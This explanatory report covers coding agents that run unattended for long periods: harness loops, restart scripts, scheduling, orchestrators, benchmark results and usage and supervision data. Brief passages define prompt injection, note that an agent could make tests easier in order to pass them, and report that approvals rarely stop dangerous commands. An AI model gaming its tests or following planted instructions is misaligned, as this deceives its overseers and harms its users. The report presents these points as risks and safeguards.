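# AI coding agents that run around the clock: what developers report and what it means for software work

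## What is a coding agent that runs around the clock?

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it meets a goal or stops. Since 2025, and widely in 2026, some software developers have left these agents working for hours or days and checked the results later. An unattended run is a stretch of work during which no one watches the agent or approves its actions. Developers who string together many unattended runs, through nights and weekends, describe their agents as running around the clock.

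In May 2026 Business Insider reported that people were carrying half-open laptops through airports, offices and ice rinks, because closing the lid would put the machine to sleep and stop the agent. A few days later, Semafor's *Codex untethers AI from the laptop* quoted the piece and attributed the habit to the amount of work in progress, since someone using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may have a dozen projects going at once and want to keep checking on them. Readers copied passages of the Business Insider piece into a forum thread, *Can’t you just disable sleep on close?*, including one about a father who puts his laptop on a shelf in a rink's changing room and glances back at it while he unties his girls' skates, and another about a 15-year-old in Arkansas building a startup with his cousin. Commenters were scornful, and several wrote that anyone who knew computers would change the power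 settings or move the job to a server.

The model behind a coding agent runs in a data centre, but the agent itself runs on a computer that has to stay awake. In *AI coding on the go*, Toppa (2026) describes leaving a co-working space while Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, was still working. The Mac's built-in command for staying awake works with the lid closed only when the laptop is plugged in, so he adapted an old script that changes the sleep settings for a chosen number of minutes. He advises against putting the running laptop in a sealed sleeve, where it may get hot. Denicola (2026), in *My Agentic Coding Setup, July 2026*, instead runs his agents on a virtual machine, a simulated computer, inside a home desktop that stays on. He can use his phone to have them fix a bug while he is on a train. These are anecdotes and don't show how many people work this way.

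### One bug fix, from request to merge

Suppose an online shop's checkout page rounds discounts wrongly, which makes an automated test fail. The developer types a sentence asking the agent to fix the failing test. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* breaks such a request into six steps: run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read those files, edit them, and run the tests again. If the test still fails, the agent uses the new error message to try again.

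The model takes in text and produces text, and cannot open a file by itself. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex divides the work between the model and software on the developer's machine. The software assembles a prompt from the request, some standing instructions, a list of available tools and a note on which folders the agent may change. It sends the prompt to the model, which processes text as tokens. A token is often a word or part of a word, and vendors also measure use in tokens. If the model requests a tool, such as a command that runs the tests, the software runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead. Everything from the user's input to that message is one turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls. The agent stops after the message,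 whether it reports a finished job or asks a question.

The harness is the software around the model. It provides tools and memory, applies permissions and contains the rules for stopping. Writers use the term differently. The programmer Simon Willison, in *How coding agents work*, defines the whole coding agent as a harness for a language model, and Bolin treats "agent" and "harness" as near synonyms, while Anthropic uses "harness" only for the software around the model. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, compares the model to an engine and describes the agent as a control loop around it. Willison's shortest definition, that an agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal, is enough for most purposes.

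This is why developers keep their laptops open. When a developer runs Claude Code or Codex locally, the model runs elsewhere but the loop runs on the laptop, and a sleeping laptop cannot run the test that the model has just requested. With Claude Code, closing the lid mainly delays the work, because the harness saves each message and tool result to a file on disk and the developer can resume the session later. Flalingo, a site that retold the Business Insider story, overstated the problem for Claude Code when it wrote that a closed lid means lost progress.

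The harness also has to manage a conversation that keeps growing. Codex sends the entire history with every query, so it resends the first error message in the rounding job with each later step. Bolin accepts that the total data sent therefore grows with the square of the conversation's length, although reusing earlier computation keeps the model's own work roughly linear. The conversation must also fit in the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that a model can use in one call. Scientific American likens it to desk space. As a conversation nears the limit, the harness replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost. Fixing a rounding bug will never take long enough to reach the limit, but a job that lasts all night very likely will, and much of the engineering behind long runs exists for that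 reason.

Once the test passes, the corrected code exists only in the agent's working copy. To get it into the product, the agent opens a pull request (PR), which proposes a change to the team's shared codebase. Continuous integration (CI), a set of automatic builds and tests, then runs on the proposed change. If CI finds a problem the agent did not check for, such as a failure in an invoice test that relied on the old rounding, the agent repeats the loop. In many teams, a person then reads and approves the change before the team merges it into the shared code. A condition that a change must meet before merging, such as a clean CI result or a colleague's approval, is called a merge gate.

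In Claude Code's manual mode, a person must approve every file edit and shell command, so an agent working overnight can stall until someone wakes up. Running unattended therefore requires looser permissions. Claude Code also has an automatic mode, in which a classifier screens most actions and blocks the risky ones. Denicola wants a disposable virtual machine so that he can eliminate approvals altogether. The machine serves as a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials an agent can reach. These limits guard against the agent's own mistakes and against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text where an agent will read it, such as in a bug report, to make the agent act against its user's wishes.

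### Four meanings of continuous running

People who talk about agents working through the night tend to mix up how long a run lasts, where it runs, what starts it and how many agents are involved.

Most people picture a round-the-clock agent as a single long run, in which one agent works on one task for many hours. By default, an agent ends its turn when the model judges the job done, which may be too early. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a command, `/goal`, that gives this judgement to a separate evaluator model. The user sets a condition, such as a home page reaching a certain performance score. Each time the agent tries to stop, the evaluator checks the condition and sends the agent back to work if it isn't met. The run ends when the condition holds or the agent reaches a set number of turns.

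A background run is one in which the agent works apart from the developer's own screen, often on a rented machine in the cloud, and hands back a result, usually a pull request. It may take only four minutes. Michael Truell, chief executive of Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, makes the case for working this way in *The third era of AI software development*. Truell argues that agents sharing the developer's machine compete for its resources and need steering in real time, so a person can manage only a few. If each agent has its own virtual machine, the developer can hand off a task, turn to something else, and later look at logs, video recordings and a live preview of the result.

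Scheduled and event-driven runs differ from both in how they start. With Claude Code's `/loop` command, a developer can have the agent check a pull request every five minutes, answer review comments and fix failing CI. The loop runs on the developer's computer and stops when the computer is turned off, while `/schedule` runs the work in the cloud. A new bug report or a failed build can also start a run. In *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), two Google Labs researchers, argue that people confuse these automatic starts with initiative. They use "autonomy" for acting without supervision and "proactivity" for deciding whether and when to act without an explicit prompt. They compared five deployed products using public documentation and placed four of them, Cursor Automations, Claude Code Routines, GitHub's Copilot coding agent and Google's Jules,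 at a level where a clock or a predefined event starts the work. They found no product documented as weighing how much an interruption would disrupt the developer, or as treating silence as a choice.

Running agents in parallel means running several at once. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) says that nearly every debate about autonomy confuses how far one agent may go with how well a person can coordinate many, and he plots the two on separate axes. Agents that edit the same folder interfere with each other, so each gets a worktree, a separate working copy of the repository. In larger set-ups, an orchestrator agent divides the job among worker agents. The typical failure, which Osmani calls "false parallelism", is that the pieces of the job overlap and the agents produce merge conflicts and duplicated decisions instead of getting more done.

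These properties can occur in any combination, but "around the clock" usually means background, triggered and parallel runs together. In one example from Anthropic's guide that has all three, a cloud routine checks a feedback channel for bug reports every hour and keeps going until it has dealt with each one. For every fix, agents try three solutions in parallel worktrees and another agent judges them. If each hourly batch took ten minutes, the agents would be busy for only four hours a day, across 24 runs, but their owner could still fairly say that they work day and night. In Anthropic's description of such set-ups, each task ends when it meets its goal, and only the routine continues until someone turns it off.

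The best-known long run also used a swarm of agents. According to Fortune (2026), Truell announced in January 2026 that Cursor's agents had built a web browser that "kind of works" after running for a week without interruption or human intervention. The week is how long the whole group ran, which is a different achievement from one agent working on one task for seven days.

### From completion to cloud agents

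AI help with programming began as completion. A model guessed the next words or lines, and the developer pressed the Tab key to accept them. Handing over a whole task required models that could take in more text and keep going for longer. In 2023, Anthropic expanded its Claude model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, from 9,000 to 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words, according to Scientific American. By Fortune's rough account, models stayed on task for a few seconds in the early days of ChatGPT, later for minutes, then for hours. Fortune calls this a horizon, but it differs from what researchers call a "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate such as 50%. Time horizon doesn't measure how long the model runs, since a model might finish a ten-hour task in one hour or spend ten hours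 failing at a short one.

Truell, writing in early 2026, divides the history of AI coding into three eras. Tab completion lasted nearly two years. Developers then began to steer agents by conversation, and Truell doubts that this second era will last even a year before cloud agents that work alone for hours replace it. Cursor's user numbers show a quick shift from the first era to the second. In March 2025 the company had about two and a half times as many Tab users as agent users, and by the time of the essay it had twice as many agent users as Tab users. His evidence for the third era comes mainly from Cursor's own staff, whose cloud agents created more than a third of the pull requests the company merged. The essay gives one company's view and appeared the day after Cursor launched the cloud agents it describes. Osmani also counts three eras, but he describes engineers switching between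 them several times during a task, which seems closer to how people work than one era cleanly replacing another.

Cloud agents were available before Truell's third era begins. OpenAI relaunched Codex in May 2025 as a cloud-based agent that could work on many tasks in parallel. Many of the tools released in 2026 were for longer and repeated work. In July, Osmani listed a goal mode and scheduled automations in Codex; the `/goal`, `/loop` and `/schedule` commands in Claude Code; and Symphony, an OpenAI specification in which every issue on a project board gets its own agent and workspace. In the week of the half-open laptops, Codex also began accepting messages from the ChatGPT phone app. Semafor's writer expected people to soon be as reachable by their teams of agents as they already are by phone.

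Not everyone wants that, and the disagreement starts with pace. Agents don't sleep, and they read code faster than people do, so a night's run can leave more changes than a developer can properly check the next day. Truell thinks recordings and previews make the output quick to judge. Osmani, though mostly enthusiastic, holds that verification will always be the bottleneck, and warns against accepting the agent's summary of its work in place of a review. Markus Eisele (2026), in *Some Days I Hate My Coding Agents*, values being able to try experiments he would not have attempted a year earlier. But every prototype gives him more to test, review and understand, and when it is time to close the laptop he keeps thinking about the next thing he could build. In the forum thread about the laptops, one reader asked how a technology sold on getting things done faster had become a reason to work 24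 hours a day.

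## How is an agent kept working for hours or days?

An agent's turn ends with a message to the user, so to keep the agent working overnight, software has to start the next turn. It also has to carry the job's state from one session to the next and stop the agent when the job is done or the money runs out.

### Restarting an agent on the same instructions

The simplest method is a script that launches the agent, waits for it to stop, and launches it again with the same instructions. Developers call this a Ralph loop and credit it to the programmer Geoffrey Huntley. In *Practical Loop Engineering*, Osmani (2026) recalls that he and others experimented with it earlier in the year, mostly on personal projects where a failed run did little harm.

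Each launch opens a new session with an empty context window. That keeps the conversation short, but the new session has no record of what the last one did. The instructions therefore have to point the agent to a file of notes, which it reads at the start and updates at the end. A version with a stop condition and a spending limit might look like this:

```
budget = 50        # dollars for the whole run
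stalled = 0        # sessions in a row without progress

while budget > 0 and stalled < 3:
    result = run_agent(
        "Read SPEC and STATUS. Do the next unfinished task.
         Run the tests. Save your work and update STATUS.",
        spending_limit = min(budget, 5))
    budget = budget - result.cost

    if all_required_tests_pass():
        stop("finished")

    if more_tests_pass_than_before():
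        stalled = 0
    else:
        stalled = stalled + 1

stop("no money or no progress: a person should look")
```

The script runs the required tests itself after every session, so the run doesn't end just because the agent reports success. The five-dollar cap prevents one bad session from using up the whole budget. The script stops after three sessions in a row without progress. Osmani applies a similar rule to single commands, where it is probably time to stop if the third attempt gives the same result as the second. An agent with permission to edit the tests could still pass them by making them easier. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* recommends stating what must not change, for example that the agent may not modify any other test file.

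OpenAI added a /goal command to Codex that Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, described as its version of the Ralph loop. The command arrived on 30 April 2026 and became generally available on 21 May, according to Vaughan (2026), in *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem*. Unlike the Ralph script, Codex continues the same conversation. When a turn ends before the goal is met, the harness adds a prompt telling the model to continue.

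### What starts the next piece of work

A goal restarts the agent as soon as it stops, which suits a job with a clear finish. Other work, such as answering review comments, arrives at unpredictable times, so a schedule or an event must start the agent.

Claude Code's `/loop` command can run at a fixed interval or let the model choose a delay between one minute and one hour. According to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, the model chooses short waits while a build is finishing and longer ones when nothing is pending. If the agent is busy through several scheduled times, it runs the task once afterwards and skips the rest. Claude Code deletes recurring tasks after seven days, which limits how long a forgotten loop can run.

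Cloud routines have no such expiry, but they do have daily limits. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* lists 5 runs a day on the Pro plan, 15 on Max, and 25 on Team and Enterprise, and any further runs count as extra usage. The hourly bug-report routine would run 24 times a day, which exceeds the limits on Pro and Max.

Microsoft's VS Code editor offers scheduled "automations" as a preview. Each one saves a prompt and runs it in a new session every hour, day or week. *VS Code Agents Can Now Work While You're Away* (Carrow, 2026) advises users to check the history for the first few mornings, because a July bug report describes the application skipping a run when it launched before the models were ready.

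An agent that can be woken by events doesn't have to keep checking for changes. In August 2026 Cursor announced in its changelog that its cloud agents could subscribe to a pull request, a Slack thread or a timer, and wake when there was new activity or the timer went off. They subscribe automatically to any pull request they open. If the invoice test in the rounding bug example failed in CI at two in the morning, the failure would wake the agent, which would correct the code and submit it again. VS Code has a similar feature called agent merge, which watches a session's pull request and has the agent deal with failed checks, requested changes and merge conflicts. Claude Code's cloud routines can start on a GitHub event or a call from another program, according to Anthropic's *Automate work with routines*.

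Agents can also start other agents. A Cursor agent can launch subagents to test its changes in fresh environments. *Weekly AI Dev News Digest* (Moore, 2026) reports that a Claude Code session can have another session on the same machine notify it when that other session next becomes idle.

These products tend to handle the user's messages first, then unfinished work, then new work. *OpenAI's Codex Goals Guide* (2026), the blog gu-log's paraphrase of OpenAI's rules, says that Codex continues a goal on its own only if the conversation is idle, no user message is waiting, no other work is pending and the budget has not run out. If a developer types `/loop` in Claude Code without a prompt, the agent first continues any unfinished work, then attends to the current pull request. It looks for bugs or simplifies code only when nothing else is pending, and its instructions rule out new initiatives.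 On a larger project, a plan file can set the task order.

### How the work survives a full context window

Developers keep important information in files the agent can reread at any time, because the summary that replaces a long conversation can lose early instructions.

Choi (2026), in *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, used this method for an experiment at OpenAI. In February 2026 he gave Codex an empty repository, full access and the job of building a design tool from scratch. It ran for about 25 hours without interruption, used about 13 million tokens and generated about 30,000 lines of code. Choi kept four text files in the repository:

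- The specification listed the goals, the constraints and the checks that would count as done.
- The plan divided the job into milestones small enough to finish in one loop, each with commands to verify it.
- The runbook told Codex to follow the plan, keep each change small and fix any failed check before moving on.
- The status file recorded finished work, decisions and their reasons, and known problems. It also let Choi leave for hours and still understand what had happened.

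The finished tool had a canvas for drawing, live collaboration across browser tabs, comments, snapshots of earlier versions and export to code. Choi calls it "not perfect or production-ready". He credits the files and constant testing for keeping the run on track. That is plausible, but he works for the company that sells the agent, and there was no second run without the files to show how much they contributed. The number of lines measures how much code Codex wrote, and a good engineer might have built the same tool with fewer.

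Version history is another form of memory. If the agent saves a version after each task, it can check in a later session what changed and return to the last good version. However, Yan, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harness-of-Harness* that the code alone does not record why the agent made a change, which failures remain or which behaviour has already passed a test. With only the code, the agent may repeat finished work or break something that was working. Their system, built for runs lasting several days, therefore passes on the test results with the code. It also gives each new session a short index of earlier plans and reports, and the agent opens the full documents only when it needs them.

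### Orchestrators, workers and separate copies

A Ralph loop does one task at a time. An orchestrator can give several tasks to workers at once. Each worker keeps the details of its own task in its own context window, while the orchestrator keeps only an overview. The extra sessions use more tokens, and someone or something has to reconcile their results.

VS Code can keep agents apart by creating a new worktree for each scheduled run, and Cursor can give each subagent its own virtual machine. At Asana, which makes project-management software, up to four agents worked in separate copies of the codebase for two weeks, rewriting old tests for a new testing library. Moore, retelling an account from OpenAI's site, writes that an engineer checked progress twice a day and reviewed every change. Rewriting tests suits agents working separately because most test files don't depend on each other.

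The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has published a more ambitious design, Super-Agent, and released its code at the end of October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Super-Agent takes coding work from GitHub and team chats* that the company calls it a research prototype and "not an official DeepSeek product". Super-Agent works on one GitHub repository and can also monitor Feishu, a workplace chat app. The team started from the premise that one person can keep track of only three to five agent sessions at a time, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils ‘Super-agent’ design to handle multiple tasks in parallel* (2026).

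In the design that the journalist 李 (2026) describes in *DeepSeek又开源了！公布Super agent架构*, a permanent session called the Router talks to people and assigns tasks but does no coding, so a lighter model is often good enough for it. Each Worker carries out one task and reports to the Router. Workers usually need the strongest model. When a chat message or code comment arrives, an ordinary program first discards it if it comes from the wrong source or sender. A language model then decides whether the remaining messages need action. Once a Worker has taken on a pull request or chat thread, later events from that request or thread go straight to that Worker. If two Workers subscribe to the same pull request, both receive its events and have a chance to notice a conflict. An external program, the Watchdog, helps the system recover after a failure.

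In DeepSeek's tests, Super-Agent finished half of its tasks within 12.4 minutes and 95% within 15.7 minutes, faster than a single session with subagents. When the team switched off the direct route to the Workers, the Router made about 30% more decisions. The tests used synthetic workloads in a simplified environment and measured scheduling, not code quality. The design also uses more tokens to save time.

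Constantin cites a Bloomberg report that Super-Agent can watch developers' group chats and suggest solutions without being asked. By default, however, the agent at first only records the messages not addressed to it that it would have acted on, Pogorelec (2026) writes in *DeepSeek open-sources Super-Agent, a coding agent that watches team chats for work*. A team can review this record before switching to automatic mode. People merge the changes unless the team designates another account to do so. The public code differs from DeepSeek's internal version and leaves out some ideas the team has described. 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 让 AI 管理 AI，我们实测了super-agent*, a hands-on test in December, found clear gaps in human intervention and permission control.

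### What ends a run

A run with a Claude Code goal ends when the evaluator model judges that the condition is met or can never be met. The evaluator reads only the conversation and cannot run commands or open files. If the goal is for all the tests to pass, the agent has to run them so that the results appear in the conversation. Osmani warns against treating the evaluator as a reviewer, since it checks only the rules the user wrote down, not whether the work is good. He prefers having a separate agent verify the change.

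Some failures end the run early. An expired login, an empty account, an unavailable model or a conversation that is still too long after being summarised will generally cancel the goal, but rate limits and overloaded servers leave the goal active. Claude Code also stops the loop if the agent replies for several turns without using a tool, a sign that it is making no progress.

A hung process could stall a run all night, so when a background command has held up work on a goal for 30 minutes, Claude Code prompts the agent to read the command's output and fix or stop anything that is stuck. It prompts again an hour later and then every two hours, but in an idle session it prompts only three times before waiting for the user.

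Spending limits vary in strictness. A user can add "or stop after 20 turns" to a Claude Code goal, but a model decides whether the limit has been reached. A guide by the developer cfpperche notes that a goal has no default cap on turns, money or time. For runs started from a script, it recommends the options `--max-turns` and `--max-budget-usd`, which the program itself enforces. *Codex CLI /goal* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex handles an optional token budget. When the budget is nearly spent, the harness prompts the model to summarise its progress and the remaining work instead of attempting new substantive changes. The script at the start of this section has no such warning, so a session that reaches its limit could leave an edit half-finished.

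Codex also stops when it reaches a problem that needs the user's input, according to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*. A developer who leaves it running overnight may therefore find in the morning that it stopped after forty minutes.

### Laptop, home machine or cloud

Where the loop runs determines what can interrupt it and what it can reach.

| Where the loop runs | What interrupts it | What it can reach |
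| :- | :- | :- |
| Laptop | Sleep, closing the app or terminal, a lost connection | The developer's own files and tools |
| Always-on machine at home | Power cuts, internet failures, restarts for updates | Whatever the owner has installed or copied there, and often other devices on the home network |
| Cloud machine | The provider's outages and usage limits | A fresh copy of the repository and any services the developer has connected |

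Anthropic warns that local scheduled tasks in Claude Code also need the app to be open. VS Code now runs agent sessions in a separate process, so Carrow could close a project folder, reopen it and find the session still running. Local sessions managed by VS Code still end when the user quits the application. An always-on machine at home has the same limits as a laptop, but it rarely goes to sleep and is rarely moved.

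A task that works on a developer's laptop may fail on a cloud machine, which starts from a fresh copy of the repository and lacks anything the developer never uploaded, such as a local test database or a settings file. Anthropic's cloud schedules also run at most once an hour, while local ones can run every minute. Companies can combine the two approaches with Cursor, whose cloud agents can run on the user's own computers or on a pool of machines the company hosts, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026). The choice of machine also affects security, because an agent can do more damage on a machine with more access.

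### What planning and testing add to a long run

Vendors rarely publish comparisons of agents with and without these features. The Harness-of-Harness study, published in September 2026 by Yan and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, includes several.

One system runs an ordinary coding agent three times in each loop, using the same model as planner, developer and tester. The planner reads the specification and the latest test report, then chooses one small improvement. The developer makes the change and is the only one allowed to edit the code. The tester receives a read-only copy, tries the software as a user would, inspects the code and writes a report for the next planner. The run ends after a fixed number of loops, whether or not the software is finished.

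In one of the benchmarks, agents build complete video games. Each game gets a score out of 100 for mechanics, content, visuals and presentation, and a game that doesn't run gets zero. On a sample of 45 games, Codex with the model GPT-5.5 averaged 49.6 after one ordinary attempt and 71.5 after three Harness-of-Harness loops. Three loops involve more work than one attempt, so the researchers also told ordinary Codex to continue twice in the same conversation, which raised its average to 58.2. Continuing therefore added about 9 points, and the loop structure added about 13 more. Extra tokens don't explain the difference, because two loops scored 64.8 while using fewer tokens than the three ordinary passes.

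| Codex with GPT-5.5, 45 games | Score | Tokens per game (millions) |
| :- | -: | -: |
| One ordinary pass | 49.6 | 2.6 |
| Three ordinary passes | 58.2 | 6.3 |
| Two structured loops | 64.8 | 5.7 |
| Three structured loops | 71.5 | 8.4 |
| Three structured loops, planner without the test results | 65.2 | 7.5 |
| Three structured loops, plan never updated | 63.4 | 7.6 |
| Three structured loops, game rebuilt from scratch each time | 63.7 | 11.1 |

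Codex scored 59.7 after one structured loop, before any test report could have influenced the code, so that early gain must come from the planning and from the developer's instructions to test each change. The reports also helped in later loops, where withholding them from the planner lowered the score by 6 points. When OpenCode ran with DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead, the first loop added less than 2 points and nearly all of the improvement came afterwards.

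Codex gained less on a benchmark in which agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. Its pass rate on hidden tests rose from 60.4% to 66.5%, mostly in the first loop. On 15 harder engineering and research tasks, the researchers ran ten loops and measured how often each version beat the others. Ordinary Codex won 27% of its comparisons, and the version after ten loops won 73%. These win rates depend heavily on what each version is compared with. The three-loop version won 71% of the time against one set and only 39% against another, which included later versions.

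For the multi-day run, the researchers gave the system a requirements document for *Fusepoint*, a first-person shooter in which the player must defuse a bomb. The requirements included a five-minute mission with two points to capture, 18 enemies and separate endings for success and failure. Codex, now using the newer model GPT-5.6-Sol, worked through 70 loops over several days. People stepped in only to restore network or model access. Yan and colleagues describe the result as a complete, playable game with a coherent story and polished visuals.

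The tester recorded 81 issues. The number of open issues grew as the game took shape and began to shrink only after loop 49. By loop 70 the system had closed 65 issues and 16 remained open. These counts come from the system's own tester, so they leave out any fault it missed. Seventeen issues, about one in five, came back after the tester had confirmed a fix, because a later change broke something that had been working.

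## How long do agents run in practice, and how closely are they watched?

Runs that last for days, like the one that produced *Fusepoint*, are rare. In companies' published usage data, a typical turn lasts about a minute, and most users have only one or two agents working at a time. But at OpenAI, the heaviest 1% of Codex users each get at least about 71 hours of agent work in a day by running several agents at once. Nearly all of these figures come from interactive sessions, in which a person types the requests, so they leave out much of the scheduled overnight work.

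### The length of a turn

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed Claude Code's turns, each lasting from when it started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

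This rise was smooth. Better models alone should have caused jumps at each new release, so Anthropic suspects that users also came to trust the tool more and gave it more ambitious tasks, while the product itself improved. It concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. But after mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people back from their holidays may have swapped hobby projects for narrower tasks at work. If changes in users and projects can shorten the longest turns, they may also have helped lengthen them in the autumn. Running time is also a poor measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn.

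Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, found longer turns among its customers in spring 2026. *AI Agent Autonomy*, from Jellyfish Research, reports that the median Claude Code turn lasted one minute, the 99th percentile was 27 minutes and the 99.9th was 94 minutes. One minute is the lowest value its formula can give, so many of the turns recorded as one minute were probably shorter. Unlike Anthropic, Jellyfish Research saw a jump with a new model, as the 99.9th percentile for Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes soon after its release and then settled near 90.

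The two companies studied different users at different times, which may explain why one figure is twice the other. Their definitions also differ. Jellyfish counts a turn as ending just before the next human input, so its figure may include time the agent spent waiting for the developer after it had finished. Jellyfish also predicts four-hour runs by the end of 2026, but bases this on time horizons, which don't measure running time.

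Neither percentile shows how many people leave agents running, because an overnight run and a ten-second answer each count as one turn. Anthropic's June follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covered about 400,000 interactive sessions, and a typical session had about four turns. A developer with ten such sessions a day would reach a thousand turns in 25 working days. A one-in-a-thousand turn could therefore happen about once a month for many busy developers, or every night for a few people.

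The follow-up measured the agent's actions per prompt rather than its running time. A prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Prompts from people who seemed expert in the task led to about 12 actions, compared with about five for novices, perhaps because experts make more precise requests, which give the agent more to do before it needs help.

### The total for a day

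OpenAI's researchers added up the time that each person's agents spent working (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026, *The Shift to Agentic AI*). For the median OpenAI employee who used Codex on 11 June 2026, agents worked a combined 2.5 hours that day. These employees include lawyers and recruiters as well as engineers. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours on an average day, up from roughly 38 in early April.

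A day's total can exceed 24 hours because the researchers add overlapping turns together. A total of 71 hours could mean about three agents running without pause or about nine working an eight-hour day. *How agents are transforming work* (2026), OpenAI's own summary of the research, says only that these users regularly generated "more than 60 hours" a day, which is consistent with the paper's more exact figure.

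OpenAI is an unusually favourable place for this kind of work, because its employees can use AI without limits and share tips with colleagues who build the tools. Outside the company, the median user ran Codex only now and then during the day, though heavy use was also growing there. Over the study period, the 99th percentile of use rose by about 25% among business accounts and 50% among individual ones, from much lower levels than at OpenAI. Among people who had used either ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, 17.3% of business users and fewer than 1% of individual users had used Codex.

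People are also giving Codex larger jobs. Johnston and colleagues took a small sample of individual users and had a model estimate how long each of their requests would take an experienced person, rather than how long Codex ran. In December 2025, 2.1% of the users made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more of human work, and by May 2026, 25.6% did.

Anthropic has published a similar comparison for its own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the agents employees directed in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. That ratio excludes groups of fully autonomous agents, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. With those included, agent hours first passed human hours in March.

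Agents can sit idle while a session is open. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that Anthropic's agents spend more time waiting for people than working. Accounts differ on how much agents wait. Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, writes that an agent is idle for 80% of an interactive session, which would leave 12 minutes of work in an hour-long session. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that waiting for human input causes 80% of the delays, but doesn't say how long the delays are. Hochstein adds that the Anthropic report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

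Some people have had reasons to run agents longer than the work required. According to SemiAnalysis, a Meta employee built a dashboard that ranked the company's 250 heaviest AI users, and staff competed for titles such as "Token Legend" by having agents do research for hours. At a company with such a ranking, hours of agent time may show little beyond how much people use the tool.

### How many agents at once

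Johnston and colleagues found that about two thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI ran no agents in parallel over a week, and most of the rest never ran more than two at once. They counted agents as parallel when turns in different conversations overlapped by more than 30 seconds. At OpenAI, only about one employee in ten ran just one agent at a time.

In its report on the first half of 2026, Jellyfish found that 84% of active users never ran more than two agents at once. Even the few who launched four or more spent over 80% of their session time attending to just one. Jellyfish concludes that human attention is the main limit, although it also mentions a lack of tools for coordinating agents. The pattern may also arise partly because many developers have only one task to hand over at a time.

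Cursor compared its most engaged users with those between the median and the 90th percentile. In *The asymmetry of token consumption*, Hollick counted anyone who had started a new chat in the previous 28 days while another agent was running.

| Users | Period | Agents at once |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Codex, business accounts | One week in June 2026 | 67.4% never ran two |
| Codex, individual accounts | Same week | 63.9% never ran two |
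| Codex, OpenAI employees | Same week | 10.7% never ran two, 28.6% reached five or more |
| Cursor, median to 90th percentile | 28 days | 25.2% started a chat while another agent ran, 3.1% while two others ran |
| Cursor, most engaged | 28 days | 86.6% started a chat while another agent ran, 40.4% while two others ran |

These figures are peaks, so someone who ran two agents for one minute counts the same as someone who does it all day. The Cursor comparison is also partly circular, because Cursor's overview page groups users by token use, and running several agents uses more tokens. People who do so are therefore more likely to be in the top group, the 10% of users who consume nearly two thirds of all tokens. The same problem affects the page's finding that 81% of these power users used subagents on 29 June 2026, against 15% of the middle group.

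### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's February study also measured how people supervise Claude Code. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval, which lets the agent act without asking. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

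Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise agents. Beginners approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work with fewer approvals and step in when something goes wrong, so on this view they are still paying attention.

Later data support the idea that approving each action was never close supervision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most of the approved commands were probably harmless. But when researchers slipped one dangerous command into a coding session with paid testers, the testers blocked it about 17% of the time early in the session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about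 shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing most of the prompts with a classifier. Even so, they suggest that a developer who stops approving every command gives up less control than it seems.

There is less evidence that experienced users watch the agent instead. Anthropic acknowledges that these users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time. The comparison also includes casual users among the newcomers but not among those with 750 sessions. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so reaching 750 sessions by the time of the study took about five a day or more. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Their turns may also contain more work, which gives them more opportunities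 to interrupt each one.

The reasons for interrupting are mixed too. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people stepped in 32% of the time to supply missing technical context or corrections, which is consistent with attentive supervision. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone. Users interrupted 9% of turns, and nobody knows whether they were watching the other 91%.

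Anthropic's interpretation is plausible only when a developer is at the screen and can interrupt. During an overnight run the developer is asleep, so the agent has to recognise when it needs help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 12% of stops were to request missing credentials or access.

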